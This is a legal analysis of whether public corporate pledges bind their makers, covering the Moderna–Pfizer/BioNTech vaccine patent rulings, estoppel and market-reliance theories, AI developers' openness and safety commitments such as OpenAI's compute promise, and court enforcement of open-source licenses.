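Richards left open whether a company could revoke its offer once someone had started to perform, a question that could matter a great deal to such a newcomer. Ireland thought it could not, which is broadly the protection that section 45 of the *Restatement* gives. Murray thought it could revoke at any time before the performance was complete. Neither side's lawyers had explored this much in cross-examination, so Richards did not feel able to decide it.

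### Whether a temporary promise can be a waiver

Pfizer and BioNTech also argued that Moderna had waived its rights under US federal law. A waiver is the intentional giving up of a known right. The experts on federal law agreed that a waiver can take effect without anyone relying on it, that a court judges the owner's intention by its words rather than its private thoughts, and that the owner cannot revoke the waiver even if it received nothing in return. These rules would have helped Pfizer and BioNTech, which had not relied on the pledge and had given Moderna nothing.

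Pfizer and BioNTech's expert was Kathleen O'Malley, a retired judge of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears all American patent appeals. Both experts accepted that a patent is a bundle of rights, and that its owner may sue over some infringements and not others. The companies argued from this that Moderna had permanently given up its right to sue over infringements during the pandemic, while keeping its right to sue over later ones.

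Moderna's expert, Donald Chisum, who writes the leading treatise on American patent law, did not think a temporary promise not to sue was a waiver. American courts have dealt with such promises under estoppel, which can hold a party to its word, and implied license, where a court infers permission from the circumstances. Both require someone to have relied on the promise. If the same promise also counted as a waiver, defendants could avoid proving reliance by giving their argument a different name.

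In his written report, Chisum had suggested that American courts might solve the problem by requiring reliance before they treated a promise of this kind as a waiver. But he withdrew the suggestion in cross-examination because of *Morgan v Sundance* (2022), where the US Supreme Court held that federal courts should not invent different waiver rules for different areas of law. He still maintained that a temporary promise could not be a waiver.

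No American court had settled the point. Pfizer and BioNTech found only three patent cases in which anyone had argued for an express waiver:

- In *Winbond*, a patent owner had said it would put its invention in the public domain if a standards body adopted it, and the body never did.
- In *Qualcomm*, the owner had hidden its patents from a standards body so that it could demand royalties later, which is the opposite of giving them up.
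- In *Presidio*, a trial court allowed a waiver defense to go forward without deciding whether it was right.

O'Malley also cited *Mallinckrodt v Medipart*, where the Federal Circuit said that a patent owner may waive its right to exclude others "in whole or in part". Richards thought the court was talking about ordinary licenses.

Richards preferred Chisum's view. An American court had said that a waived right must be "gone beyond recall", but Moderna would have regained all its patent rights as soon as the pandemic ended. Richards acknowledged the fair reply that the right to sue over a dose sold in 2021 is different from the right to sue over a dose sold in 2024, and that Moderna would never have regained the first. He wrote that he "might well have been attracted" to this argument if O'Malley had found stronger support for it.

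Richards also held that even if the pledge had been a waiver, Moderna had validly retracted it in March 2022. The experts had agreed that nobody can "revoke" a waiver, but legal treatises say that the owner can "retract" one until the other side has materially changed its position in reliance on it. Richards admitted that the lawyers had hardly explored the difference with the witnesses. If he was right, irrevocability gives very little protection to someone who has not relied on the waiver, and Pfizer and BioNTech's promising argument would have failed anyway.

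O'Malley thought Moderna at least had to give reasonable notice. She relied on a case in which the court required a hotel franchisor that had regularly accepted late payments to give notice before insisting on punctual payment again. Richards explained this as a rule of New York law about the particular contract, not as part of the federal law of waiver. Moderna had to communicate its retraction but did not have to give advance warning.

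Pfizer and BioNTech also faced the more basic problem that a waiver under US federal law is a defense in an American court to a claim about American patents. Richards was deciding whether they had infringed British patents, and English law has no equivalent concept.

### Permission until the next press release

English law did give them a defence, because under section 60 of the Patents Act 1977 people infringe a patent only if they act without the owner's consent. Richards accepted that promising not to sue is not always the same as consenting. If you tell a neighbor that you won't sue him for driving your car to the supermarket, you have not necessarily agreed that he may take it. But a patent is only a right to stop others, which the owner can enforce only by suing, so an owner who promises not to enforce it is giving permission. Moderna's pledge could count as consent without mentioning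 the United Kingdom or its patent statute.

The boilerplate prevented the pledge from being an offer but not from being consent, since a person can let someone use a thing now without promising anything about the future.

Richards also considered an obstacle that neither side had mentioned. An appeal judge, Lord Justice Aldous, had once said that consent under section 60 "must mean contractual consent". Richards did not treat this as binding, because the earlier case was about what a patent owner permits by selling a product. A higher court might give the remark more weight, so even the protection that Pfizer and BioNTech won is not entirely secure.

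Because the permission was not contractual, Moderna could withdraw it. Pfizer and BioNTech had argued in writing that it was irrevocable but did not pursue this at the end of the trial. Richards would have rejected the argument because, he said, "consent" in ordinary English is something people can give and then take back. Pfizer and BioNTech also argued that Moderna should have given them a reasonable time to stop, citing a case in which the court had required notice before a permission ended. Richards replied that the permission in that case had been a kind of contract, formed by the parties' conduct. Pfizer and BioNTech had no contract, so they were not entitled to notice. Their permission lasted from 8 October 2020 until 7 March 2022, the day Moderna published its update.

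This is harsh on a manufacturer, which cannot redesign a vaccine or negotiate a license overnight. Richards himself had said that manufacturers would need to know precisely when they started to infringe. Moderna limited the harm by claiming only money, but another patent owner might also ask the court to stop production. Ian Turner, a lawyer quoted in his firm Pinsent Masons' commentary *Patent judgments highlight ramifications of Covid vaccine pledges*, was less sympathetic to the manufacturers. He thought Pfizer and BioNTech should have seen that they might need a license as soon as Moderna modified the pledge, "if not before".

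The permission that Moderna's competitors did have helped them less than it may seem, because Moderna was not claiming damages for that period. But Moderna had reserved the right to argue that the earlier infringements had given them a head start, and that damages for later sales should reflect this. That argument presumably fails if the earlier sales did not infringe.

### What the trial did not test

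Pfizer and BioNTech accepted that they had not relied on the pledge in making their vaccine. They had argued that Moderna was bound under the American rules on estoppel and implied license, but they abandoned those arguments before the trial. The case therefore gives little guidance on a company that builds a factory because a patent owner has promised not to sue. If anything, Richards's findings leave room for such a company to win. The experts agreed that American courts can protect people who rely on a temporary promise not to sue, and on Richards's view of waiver, the owner can no longer retract the waiver once someone has materially changed position.

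His findings about American law also carry limited authority. He had to predict what American courts would do, largely by deciding which expert had held up better in cross-examination. On waiver, he said that reading every American case himself would not have given him the answer. An American judge could disagree with him and would not need experts to explain the law.

The main published criticism is Contreras (2024), *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*. He welcomes the finding that the pledge had legal effect, but thinks Richards gave far too much weight to a paragraph that companies habitually attach to press releases and that "almost certainly played no role" in Moderna's thinking. He urges other courts to disregard it, arguing that otherwise companies in telecommunications, transportation and agriculture may stop trusting the patent pledges they depend on.

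Courts judge these statements by how a reasonable reader would understand them, so it matters little whether anyone at Moderna was thinking about vaccine makers when they added the paragraph. Contreras is probably right that nobody was. Without the paragraph, Pfizer and BioNTech would probably still have lost, because they would have made the vaccine regardless of the pledge, so there would have been no acceptance or consideration. Richards rejected the waiver mainly because the promise was temporary, and he thought people could withdraw consent in any case. The paragraph would do more damage to a newcomer that had started production because of the pledge. Such a company could easily show acceptance and consideration, and would lose only because there had been no offer.

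Contreras also disputes the idea that Pfizer did not rely on the pledge. He argues that even if Pfizer would have made the vaccine anyway, it would have charged a different price if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty. This is a good argument, but Richards did not have to consider it because of Pfizer's concession in England. Pfizer would still need evidence that the pledge influenced a price, because it reached its first agreement with the British government three months before the pledge and signed further supply agreements four days after it.

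### Düsseldorf and the cases still open

The Regional Court in Düsseldorf (Landgericht Düsseldorf) reached the same result on 5 March 2025, in case 4b O 62/22. According to the court's press release, *Patentkammer gibt Klage von Moderna gegen Pfizer/BioNTech statt* (2025), Pfizer and BioNTech did not deny using the patent but argued that Moderna's permission, given in October 2020, had lasted until 5 May 2023. The judges held that Moderna had revoked the permission with its second press release, on 7 March 2022. They ordered Pfizer and BioNTech to disclose how much they had used the patent, the prices they had charged and the profits they had made, and declared that the companies owed compensation and damages. The court will set the amount in separate proceedings.

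The press release does not name the legal doctrine behind the decision. The outcome fits the German idea of simple consent, which Maracke and Metzger had described years earlier. Two courts from different legal traditions arrived at the same date.

The German ruling was not final. Klos reported in August 2025 that an appeal was pending, but that the appeal court would probably wait for the European Patent Office, which was due to consider the patent's validity in September 2026. If the patent is found invalid, the German courts may not need to rule further on the pledge.

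In England, the dispute about the pledge is over. Pfizer and BioNTech appealed in the wider case over the patent's validity, not the pledge, and lost in the Court of Appeal in August 2025. The UK Supreme Court's *BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others* (2025) records that on 8 December 2025 the justices refused to hear a further appeal.

An American ruling on the pledge would be more valuable, since Moderna is an American company and much of the argument in London was about American law, but there has been none so far. According to Big Molecule Watch's *Vaccine Patent Litigation*, the judge in Massachusetts put Moderna's lawsuit on hold in April 2024 because two of the three patents in the case were being challenged. *A return to normalcy* (Noonan, 2026) reports that the patent office's appeal board has since found both invalid and that the decision is under appeal.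 Moderna has not announced a settlement with Pfizer and BioNTech, and *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts, listed its lawsuits against them in all six countries as outstanding.

In April 2026, CureVac, which BioNTech had bought a few months earlier, sued Moderna over ten mRNA patents. ip fray's *Moderna calls itself the "true innovator"* (2026) reports that Moderna, now the defendant, responded by citing a broken promise not to assert patents.

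### Withdrawing a pledge about AI

The vaccine rulings apply most directly to OpenAI's promise to use its patents only defensively. Suppose a British start-up uses a technique that OpenAI has patented in the United Kingdom and meets the conditions of the pledge. After two years, OpenAI withdraws the pledge in a blog post. On Richards's reasoning, the start-up would owe nothing for those two years but would need a license to keep using the technique, unless it could show that it had a contract or had relied on the pledge.

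In the United States, the wording of OpenAI's pledge might help the start-up. Chisum objected to treating Moderna's pledge as a waiver because it was temporary. OpenAI has not set an end date, so its pledge isn't obviously temporary, although it isn't clearly permanent either. But the pledge has conditions, and *Winbond* suggests that there is no waiver if a condition remains unmet. OpenAI could argue that the start-up had failed to meet one by harming it in some way.

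A pledge to publish or test a model gives outsiders much less protection if it is withdrawn. Pfizer and BioNTech needed Moderna's permission to use its patents, and the pledge gave them that permission for seventeen months. A developer's promise to test its models doesn't permit anyone else to do anything, so nobody has past use to protect if the developer withdraws it. A regulator might still ask whether the promise was honest while it lasted.

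Like Moderna, AI developers reserve the right to change their minds. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments said that their approaches "may evolve", and a developer could cite this in the same way. But the wording is weaker than Moderna's, because it does not deny that the companies are making a promise in the meantime. A developer whose shares trade in the United States, such as Microsoft or Meta, could add the full securities paragraph to a press release about safety. Moderna's paragraph listed "will" among the words that identify a forward-looking statement, and it is hard to write a pledge without that word.

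How the developer withdraws the pledge may also matter. Moderna published its new position, and its competitors knew about it at once. Calling the change an "update" made no difference, so a developer that publishes a new version of its safety framework that omits an old promise has probably withdrawn that promise, whatever it calls the document. A developer that quietly deletes a sentence from its website is in a weaker position, at least toward someone who was using its technology with its permission, because Richards held that the retraction of a waiver takes effect only once it reaches the other side.

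Businesses that depend on a pledge can protect themselves by asking for a signed agreement while the company is still making promises, as Richards suggested to vaccine makers.

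## When others have relied on a pledge

Businesses often act on a company's public pledge without asking for a signed agreement, for example by hiring staff or building a product. If the company then changes its mind, American law can sometimes help them without a contract, through a rule called promissory estoppel. A related rule, equitable estoppel, protects people whom the company sues. Anyone using either rule must prove reliance, meaning that they changed their position because of what the company said or did. In England, Pfizer and BioNTech accepted that they had not relied on Moderna's pledge.

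### Two kinds of estoppel

Estoppel began as a way to help people who had acted on a false statement of fact. *Promissory Estoppel as a Consideration Substitute* gives the example of Giles, who digs a well after Lord Blicester misleads him about where the boundary between their land runs. Once Giles has finished, the lord reveals that the well is on the lord's land. In such cases, English judges refused to let the person who had misled the other prove the truth.

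Pledges don't fit this rule well, because a company that says what it will do next year isn't stating a fact and may be sincere. American judges extended the rule to promises. In *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898), the Supreme Court of Nebraska enforced a grandfather's promise of money because his granddaughter had relied on it when she quit her job. Samuel Williston, a leading writer on contracts, named the new rule "promissory estoppel" in 1920. Some lawyers at first expected it to cover only gifts to relatives and charities, but courts applied it much more widely, according to the casebook chapter *Promissory Estoppel*.

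The modern version is section 90 of the *Restatement*. The company must have made a promise that it should reasonably have expected to make someone act or hold back from acting. Someone must have done so because of the promise, and a judge must be satisfied that only enforcing it would avoid injustice. The person who relied on the promise can be "a third person", someone other than the person the company made it to, which is useful for pledges addressed to nobody in particular. The judge may limit the remedy to what justice requires.

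The software firm that hired two engineers and rented servers because of Musk's post about Grok 3 would have an arguable claim under section 90. It would first have to persuade a judge that "in about 6 months" was a promise, and that Musk should have expected developers to spend money because of it. Dated emails and invoices could show that the firm spent its money for that reason. xAI's lawyers would probably answer that no sensible business relies on a social media post without license terms, especially when the license for Grok 2.5 already restricted commercial derivatives. If the firm won, it would most likely recover only what it had spent.

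Equitable estoppel doesn't require a promise. In an American patent case, the defendant has to show that the patent owner's conduct led it to believe the owner would not sue, that it relied on that belief, and that it would suffer material harm if the lawsuit went ahead. Silence can count as misleading conduct, for example if the owner threatens to sue and then does nothing for years. A defendant who proves all this defeats the claim but receives no damages, whereas a person with a good claim under section 90 can sue for money.

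English courts normally allow promissory estoppel only as a defense. The modern English rule comes from *Central London Property Trust v High Trees House* (1947), in which a landlord had halved the rent on a block of flats during the war. Mr Justice Denning thought the landlord could not later have demanded the full rent for the years when the flats stood partly empty. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), a divorced woman tried to use the principle to sue her former husband, who had promised her £100 a year and never paid. She had not asked a court for maintenance. The Court of Appeal ruled against her. Denning, by then a member of that court, explained that the principle stops people from insisting on their strict rights but does not give anyone a new right to sue. Otherwise, people could enforce a promise without having given anything for it, and the requirement of consideration would mean very little.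 Her decision not to seek maintenance was not consideration either, because her former husband had not asked her to stay out of court.

English law makes an exception for some promises about land, which is unlikely to help with AI. So a British firm waiting for Grok 3 would need a contract. But if a company had promised not to enforce a right against the firm and then sued to enforce it, the firm could raise the promise in its defense.

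### Why Google's jury said yes and then no

In 2012 a jury in San Francisco had to decide separately whether a company's public conduct had invited others to rely on it and whether anyone had done so. The case concerned Java, a programming language created by Sun Microsystems. Anyone could use the language, but Sun licensed its large library of ready-made Java code. Google wanted to use Java in Android, its phone software, and negotiated with Sun for months without reaching an agreement. It then wrote most of the code itself but copied the names and organization of 37 packages from Sun's library so that programmers could use commands they already knew.

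In November 2007 Sun's chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz, congratulated Google on Android in a blog post. Other Sun executives also praised Android, and Schwartz later testified that Sun had decided not to sue. After buying Sun, Oracle sued Google in August 2010.

The jury found that Google had proved that Sun or Oracle behaved in a way they knew, or should have known, would reasonably lead Google to believe it needed no license. But it found that Google had not proved that it "in fact reasonably relied on such conduct" when deciding to use the material without one, as Managing IP's *Google prevails in Android attack* reported. These were questions 4A and 4B on the verdict form of 7 May 2012, which is included in *Joint Appendix Volume 1* (2020), a collection of documents from the case.

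The jurors gave no reasons, but the timing was a problem for Google. Schwartz's blog post congratulated Google on releasing Android, so it could hardly have influenced Android's design. Google kept investing in Android after the post, which might also count as reliance, but the jurors had to consider only how Google had originally decided to use the material. The failed negotiations probably hurt Google too, since a company that has tried to buy a license will find it hard to argue that it believed it didn't need one.

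According to the form, the judge would use the two answers only to help him rule on issues that were his to decide. On 31 May 2012 Judge William Alsup held that copyright did not protect the structure Google had copied, so he did not need to rule on equitable estoppel at that point. He did reject Google's arguments that Sun had waived its rights or given Google an implied license. He accepted that Sun had decided not to sue, but thought it could change its mind as long as it had not induced Google to rely on that decision. An appeals court later reversed him on copyright, and Google won in the US Supreme Court in 2021 because its copying was fair use.

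A more recent patent case reached the same result on reliance. Fraunhofer, a German research organization, had helped the satellite radio company Sirius XM develop its technology, then said nothing about infringement from 2010 to 2015 and later sued. A trial judge accepted Sirius XM's defense of equitable estoppel. According to the law firm Finnegan, the Federal Circuit agreed that the silence was misleading but reversed the ruling because the evidence suggested that Sirius XM had chosen the technology for market reasons. The case went back to the trial court.

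Equitable estoppel succeeded in *Aspex Eyewear v. Clariti Eyewear*, a 2010 Federal Circuit case. In 2003, Aspex wrote to Clariti accusing it of infringing patents on eyeglass frames with magnetic clip-on lenses. Clariti asked for details, but Aspex stopped pursuing the matter, then sued about three years later. By then Clariti had expanded its sales of the frames. The court upheld the defense because Clariti had made business decisions after Aspex's misleading silence began, when Clariti could still have dropped the product cheaply.

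A start-up that wants to rely on OpenAI's promise to use its patents only defensively should record when and why it chose a particular technique. If its engineers picked the technique because it was the fastest and its lawyers discovered the pledge afterwards, the start-up would be in much the same position as Sirius XM. A memo showing that the start-up compared the patented technique with an unpatented alternative, and chose the patented one because of the pledge, would be excellent evidence of reliance.

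### Presuming that a whole market relied

Few businesses write such memos, and Contreras (2015), in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges*, proposed that courts stop expecting them to. A patent holder addresses its pledge to the whole market, he argues, because it wants an entire industry to invest in a common technology without fear of lawsuits.

Individual companies often can't prove that they relied on a pledge, even if it worked as its maker intended. In his work cataloguing patent pledges, Contreras cites a count of 251 technical standards in one laptop. Its manufacturer is unlikely to have looked up the pledges for all of them. Companies also change the wording of their pledges, and some pledges disappear from websites. The Eco-Patent Commons, whose pledges are irrevocable, announced in 2011 that Hitachi had pledged a recycling patent, but didn't identify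 it. By mid-2012 the patent was missing from the group's catalog, and outsiders couldn't tell which one it was. Contreras wants a public registry partly for this reason.

He turned to securities law for a solution. An investor who sues a company for lying would ordinarily have to show that she knew of the statement and bought shares because of it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court relaxed that requirement by adopting the "fraud on the market" rule. Estevez (2014) explains that courts presume people who trade in an efficient market relied on all important public information about the company, so investors needn't prove they knew of a particular misstatement. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

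Contreras would apply a similar presumption to promissory estoppel. Any participant in the relevant market could enforce a public pledge, unless the patent holder showed that the participant had knowingly rejected it. He would also hold later buyers of the patents to the pledge, which matters because patents change hands frequently. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against N-Data, which had acquired a patent on fast Ethernet networking and refused to honor an earlier owner's promise to license it for a flat fee of $1,000. N-Data settled and agreed to keep the promise, but under Contreras's theory a manufacturer could have enforced it without waiting for a regulator.

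The comparison with shares has a weakness. An investor who has never read a company's announcements still pays a price that reflects them, because other traders have read them. A laptop manufacturer has no equivalent price from which to learn whether someone has pledged a patent. Contreras partly answers this by arguing that manufacturers may reasonably assume that patents are subject to pledges if pledges are common and well understood in their industry. That is plausible for Wi-Fi, where companies routinely make FRAND commitments. AI developers have no settled practice of releasing their models, so a firm that had never heard of Musk's post could hardly argue that it had assumed xAI would release Grok 3.

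### Which pledges Contreras would enforce

Contreras wants courts to enforce only some pledges. He sorts patent pledges by what the company hopes to achieve, and asks whether each type is likely to make other people act.

| Type of pledge | What the company wants | Example | Should it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | Others to adopt a technology it favors | Microsoft's promise of cheap licenses for its email synchronization patents | Yes |
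| Collective action | Other companies to make the same pledge | Promises not to sell patents to firms that buy them in order to sue | Usually |
| Voluntary restraint | A regulator, a court or the market to trust it with its patents | Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's assurances to the US Justice Department in 2012 | Sometimes |
| Philanthropic | A better public image | Promises not to assert software patents against very small businesses | Seldom |

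Pledges of restraint, such as promises not to seek injunctions, are the hardest to classify. In 2012 the Justice Department was reviewing three large patent deals, including Google's purchase of Motorola Mobility. Apple, Google and Microsoft each assured the department that they would not seek injunctions over certain wireless standards, and it cited these assurances as key factors when it approved the deals. Contreras argues that such a promise should be fully enforceable because the regulator acted on it. He is less concerned about promises made to judges during a lawsuit, since a judge who wants to rely on one can put it into an order.

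Some AI safety pledges might be enforceable on this basis. Ordinary members of the public rarely do anything because a developer has promised to test its models, but competitors and governments might. Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments together, and if one of them accepted burdensome limits because the others had done the same, the case would resemble a collective-action pledge. A government might also decide not to legislate because developers had promised to regulate themselves, and that promise would be close to the assurances of 2012. The White House commitments are a poor example, because the administration announced at the same time that it would keep pursuing legislation.

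Many pledges belong to more than one category, as Contreras acknowledges. Tesla's patent pledge could help the environment and also help Tesla, by encouraging others to build electric cars and charging stations to its design. A company that wants to escape its pledge will naturally emphasize the charitable side. A company could easily describe a promise to help end a pandemic as philanthropy, but when Moderna sued, Contreras (2022) argued in *No Take-Backs* that the company's attempt to withdraw its vaccine pledge should fail.

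### Objections to the theory

No higher court has told judges to presume reliance on pledges. The Supreme Court created the presumption for investors under a federal law against securities fraud, whereas promissory estoppel is mostly state law, and section 90 covers a promise that actually makes someone act. A judge who presumed that a pledge had this effect on a whole market would be changing the rule considerably. Contreras presents his theory as new and says it is needed because of shortcomings in contract, property and antitrust law. Even with the presumption, a company could still prove that someone had rejected its pledge.

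No court appears to have adopted the theory, probably in part because judges have had little need for it in the cases with the most money at stake. According to Sidak's *The FRAND Contract*, courts applying the laws of Wisconsin, Washington and France have treated FRAND commitments as contracts that manufacturers can enforce as third-party beneficiaries. A manufacturer that can sue on a contract doesn't have to show reliance. Sidak mentions one American administrative court that disagreed, and quotes Contreras's own doubt that some of these commitments are definite enough to enforce. The theory would matter most for pledges made outside standards bodies, but hardly any of those have led to a judgment.

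Companies might also respond by making fewer pledges. If an executive's promise could give a whole industry the right to sue, lawyers would advise executives to keep quiet or to attach a disclaimer like Moderna's. But some companies may still have reason to make pledges that others can trust, because, on Contreras's account, companies make pledges expecting to profit from them. IBM supported the Linux operating system, partly by promising not to assert patents against it. Within four years, its Linux-related services earned twice as much as all its patent-related sources, according to a figure Contreras takes from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler.

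This reply is convincing only for openness pledges. A developer that wants programmers to build on its models gains little from a promise they don't trust. But a safety pledge can earn a developer good publicity even if no one can enforce it, so the threat of lawsuits might well discourage such pledges.

The theory could also make companies liable for remarks that nobody took very seriously. In 2013 Cisco's general counsel admitted in an online article for Forbes that the company had sold some patents to a firm that buys patents in order to sue, and added that it "won't do it again". Verizon's general counsel made a similar promise at a symposium. Contreras agrees that courts shouldn't treat every offhand comment by an executive as binding, but believes that companies mean at least some of these informal statements as commitments. He concedes that distinguishing commitments from aspirations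 will take more work. That could be difficult with remarks like Musk's one-word "Yes" about Grok 3.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control future AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, which at an AI company comes mainly from expensive specialized chips.

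Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen anonymous sources, some of whom feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, told him that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". By then OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people and was moving them to other work. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

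Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the last. On the last reading, the share the New Yorker reported would have been enough at the time, and OpenAI would have until July 2027 to provide the rest. The company could also argue that it made the promise to a field of research rather than a particular team, and that other safety work counts. A judge might be skeptical, since OpenAI announced the promise and the team together and then closed the team. But the person suing would need the company's internal records to settle the point.

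A researcher who left a secure university job to join the team because of the promise would have the best case for reliance. OpenAI's announcement also invited machine-learning specialists to apply, and because they can do little research without chips, the company should have expected the promised computing power to attract them. If she had asked about the 20% in her interviews, or turned down a better-paid offer elsewhere, she would have good evidence that she joined because of the promise. A researcher already at OpenAI who stayed because of it could make a similar argument, since section 90 also covers people who refrain from acting.

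She would have difficulty showing a loss. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a pharmacist resigned from his job and declined another offer because a clinic had promised him a position, which it then withdrew. The Supreme Court of Minnesota let him recover what he had lost by quitting and by declining the other offer. The OpenAI researcher did get her job, and it may well have paid more than the university did. She could perhaps claim her moving costs and any drop in income after the team closed, but it is hard to assign a dollar value to a year of research that she couldn't carry out properly.

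Her employment contract could also weaken her case, because such contracts often state that they replace all earlier promises, making it harder to argue that she reasonably relied on a blog post. If OpenAI had written the 20% into the contract, she would have to sue for breach of contract instead. According to the practice guide's chapter on *Promissory Estoppel*, a plaintiff can't use that doctrine for a promise that is part of a valid contract. Kahn also reported that departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticize OpenAI or risk losing their vested shares. Those terms gave the people who knew most about the broken promise a strong financial reason to say nothing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the paperwork.

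Even if she won, a court would almost certainly award her money rather than order OpenAI to hand over a fifth of its 2023 computing power, because a judge would then have to supervise how the company allocates chips to a team that no longer exists.

A business customer would have a weaker claim. Suppose an insurer chose OpenAI over a cheaper rival because the promise impressed its risk committee, which recorded this in its minutes. The minutes would be decent evidence of reliance, though OpenAI could reply that it had been addressing researchers, not software buyers. The insurer's main problem would be proving a loss, because it received the service it paid for. It might claim the difference in price between the two suppliers, or the cost of switching, if it could persuade a judge that compensation was needed to avoid injustice. Contreras's presumption would not help much with proving a loss,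 because it only supplies proof of reliance.

A member of the public who was simply reassured by the promise would have no claim under section 90. She didn't do anything or give anything up because of what OpenAI said, and the possibility that future AI is now less safe is not a loss that a court can measure. An advocacy group that had abandoned a campaign for mandatory safety spending because of the promise would at least have changed its position. It could try to recover money it lost by calling off the campaign, such as the cost of canceled bookings, if it could show that OpenAI should have expected campaigners to react that way.

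## Open licenses and promises to stay open

A business that uses a model already released under an open license is fairly safe, even if it can't prove it relied on a pledge, because the license permits the use as long as the business follows its terms. A promise to release the next model openly doesn't permit anyone to do anything yet.

### How judges came to enforce free licenses

An open-source license lets anyone copy, change and pass on a program without paying, on certain terms. For years, programmers used such licenses but American judges rarely dealt with them. In *Taking the Case*, Wacha (2004) still asked whether an American court would enforce the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the core of the Linux operating system. A court in Munich enforced the GPL the same year.

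The leading American ruling is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project whose software programs the chips inside model trains. Anyone could download it for free under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program, and Jacobsen accused the company of copying his project's files while leaving out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of what it had changed. Katzer admitted the copying but argued that the license allowed it.

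The trial judge thought the license was so broad that ignoring its terms could only be a breach of contract. That would have left Jacobsen with very little, because he had charged nothing for the software and both sides later admitted that there might be no way to calculate his contract damages. He wanted an injunction, which was easier to get for copyright infringement because courts in that part of the country then presumed that infringement caused irreparable harm.

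The appeal depended on the difference between a condition and a covenant. Suppose a photographer lets a magazine print her picture on condition that her name appears under it. If the magazine omits her name, it has printed the picture without permission and infringed her copyright. If the magazine also promises to mail her a copy of the issue and forgets, it has broken a covenant, which is an ordinary contractual promise, but it still has permission to print the picture.

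The appeal judges held that Jacobsen's terms were conditions. The Artistic License allowed people to change and distribute the files "provided that" they did certain things, and under California law those two words usually introduce a condition. The judges also held that a free license can have economic value. Jacobsen's project gained users, collaborators and improvements because the notices led people back to its website. The judges wrote that an owner may ask for compliance with such terms instead of a fee, and that this compliance deserves "no less legal recognition".

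According to a filing published by JMRI, Jacobsen's project, no appellate court had interpreted an open-source license before this case. But the appeals court only sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider the injunction. In January 2009 the trial judge refused it again because Jacobsen had not produced evidence of harm, and the parties settled in 2010.

A later case, *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), also limited what an owner can turn into a condition. It concerned a ban on using automated players in the game World of Warcraft. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a license term is copyright infringement only if the term is connected to one of the owner's rights under copyright law, such as the right to copy or distribute. Using an automated player did not infringe any of those rights, so the ban was a covenant. Many restrictions in AI licenses concern what people do with a model, so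 breaking them may not be copyright infringement either.

### A television buyer asks for the source code

If a license is also a contract, people other than the copyright owner may be able to enforce it. Artifex, an American company, offered its document software Ghostscript under either the GPL or a paid license. Hancom, a South Korean software company, built Ghostscript into its products without paying and, according to Artifex, without supplying the source code, the form of a program that programmers read and edit. According to the law firm WSGR, Hancom argued that it had never signed anything, that federal copyright law displaced any contract claim, and that it did its development outside the United States.

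In April 2017 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss *Artifex Software, Inc. v. Hancom, Inc*. Under the GPL, anyone who uses Ghostscript without a commercial license agrees to the GPL's terms, and Artifex alleged that Hancom had used it without one. Quartz's headline, *A federal court has ruled that an open-source license is an enforceable contract*, slightly overstated the ruling, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In September Corley also refused to give Hancom judgment on the contract claim without a trial. The companies then settled. Artifex would have found it unusually easy to prove its loss, since it sold commercial licenses for the same software.

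Artifex owned its software, but the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit that defends open-source licensing, is trying to enforce the GPL as a customer. In 2018 it bought a Vizio television and found software on it licensed under the GPL's second version, GPLv2. A company that distributes such software must either include the source code or offer it in writing to "any third party". The nonprofit was dissatisfied with what Vizio sent and sued in California in October 2021. Its page about the case says it is seeking no money, only specific performance, an order to hand over the code.

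Vizio tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that the GPL is purely a copyright license. LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reported that a federal judge disagreed in May 2022 and returned the case to state court. In December 2023 the state judge, Sandy Leal, also refused to rule for Vizio without a trial. DLA Piper (2024) notes that she applied a 2019 California Supreme Court decision on third-party beneficiaries. Under that decision, outsiders can sue on a contract only if a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit people like them, and if letting them sue fits the parties' aims and reasonable expectations. The words "any third party" help the nonprofit, but Vizio can answer that programmers who put their work under the GPL expected to enforce it themselves.

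The nonprofit has a second argument, which doesn't depend on the programmers' intentions. It alleges that a menu on the television offered the source code on request, and that one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. If so, Vizio's menu would resemble the advertisement in *Carlill*. In December 2025 Leal provisionally found that the request had created a direct contract, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). But Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* reports that in February 2026, in the latest ruling on the question, she left both arguments for trial. The evidence conflicted about what the license was intended to cover, and about who had asked Vizio for the code and when.

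Washington (2026) wrote in June on the car website Torque News that a win for the nonprofit could also expose carmakers to legal risk, because their dashboards run on open-source software. The trial was due in August 2026, but no verdict appears to have been reported. Even a clear win would not bind other courts unless a higher court upheld it.

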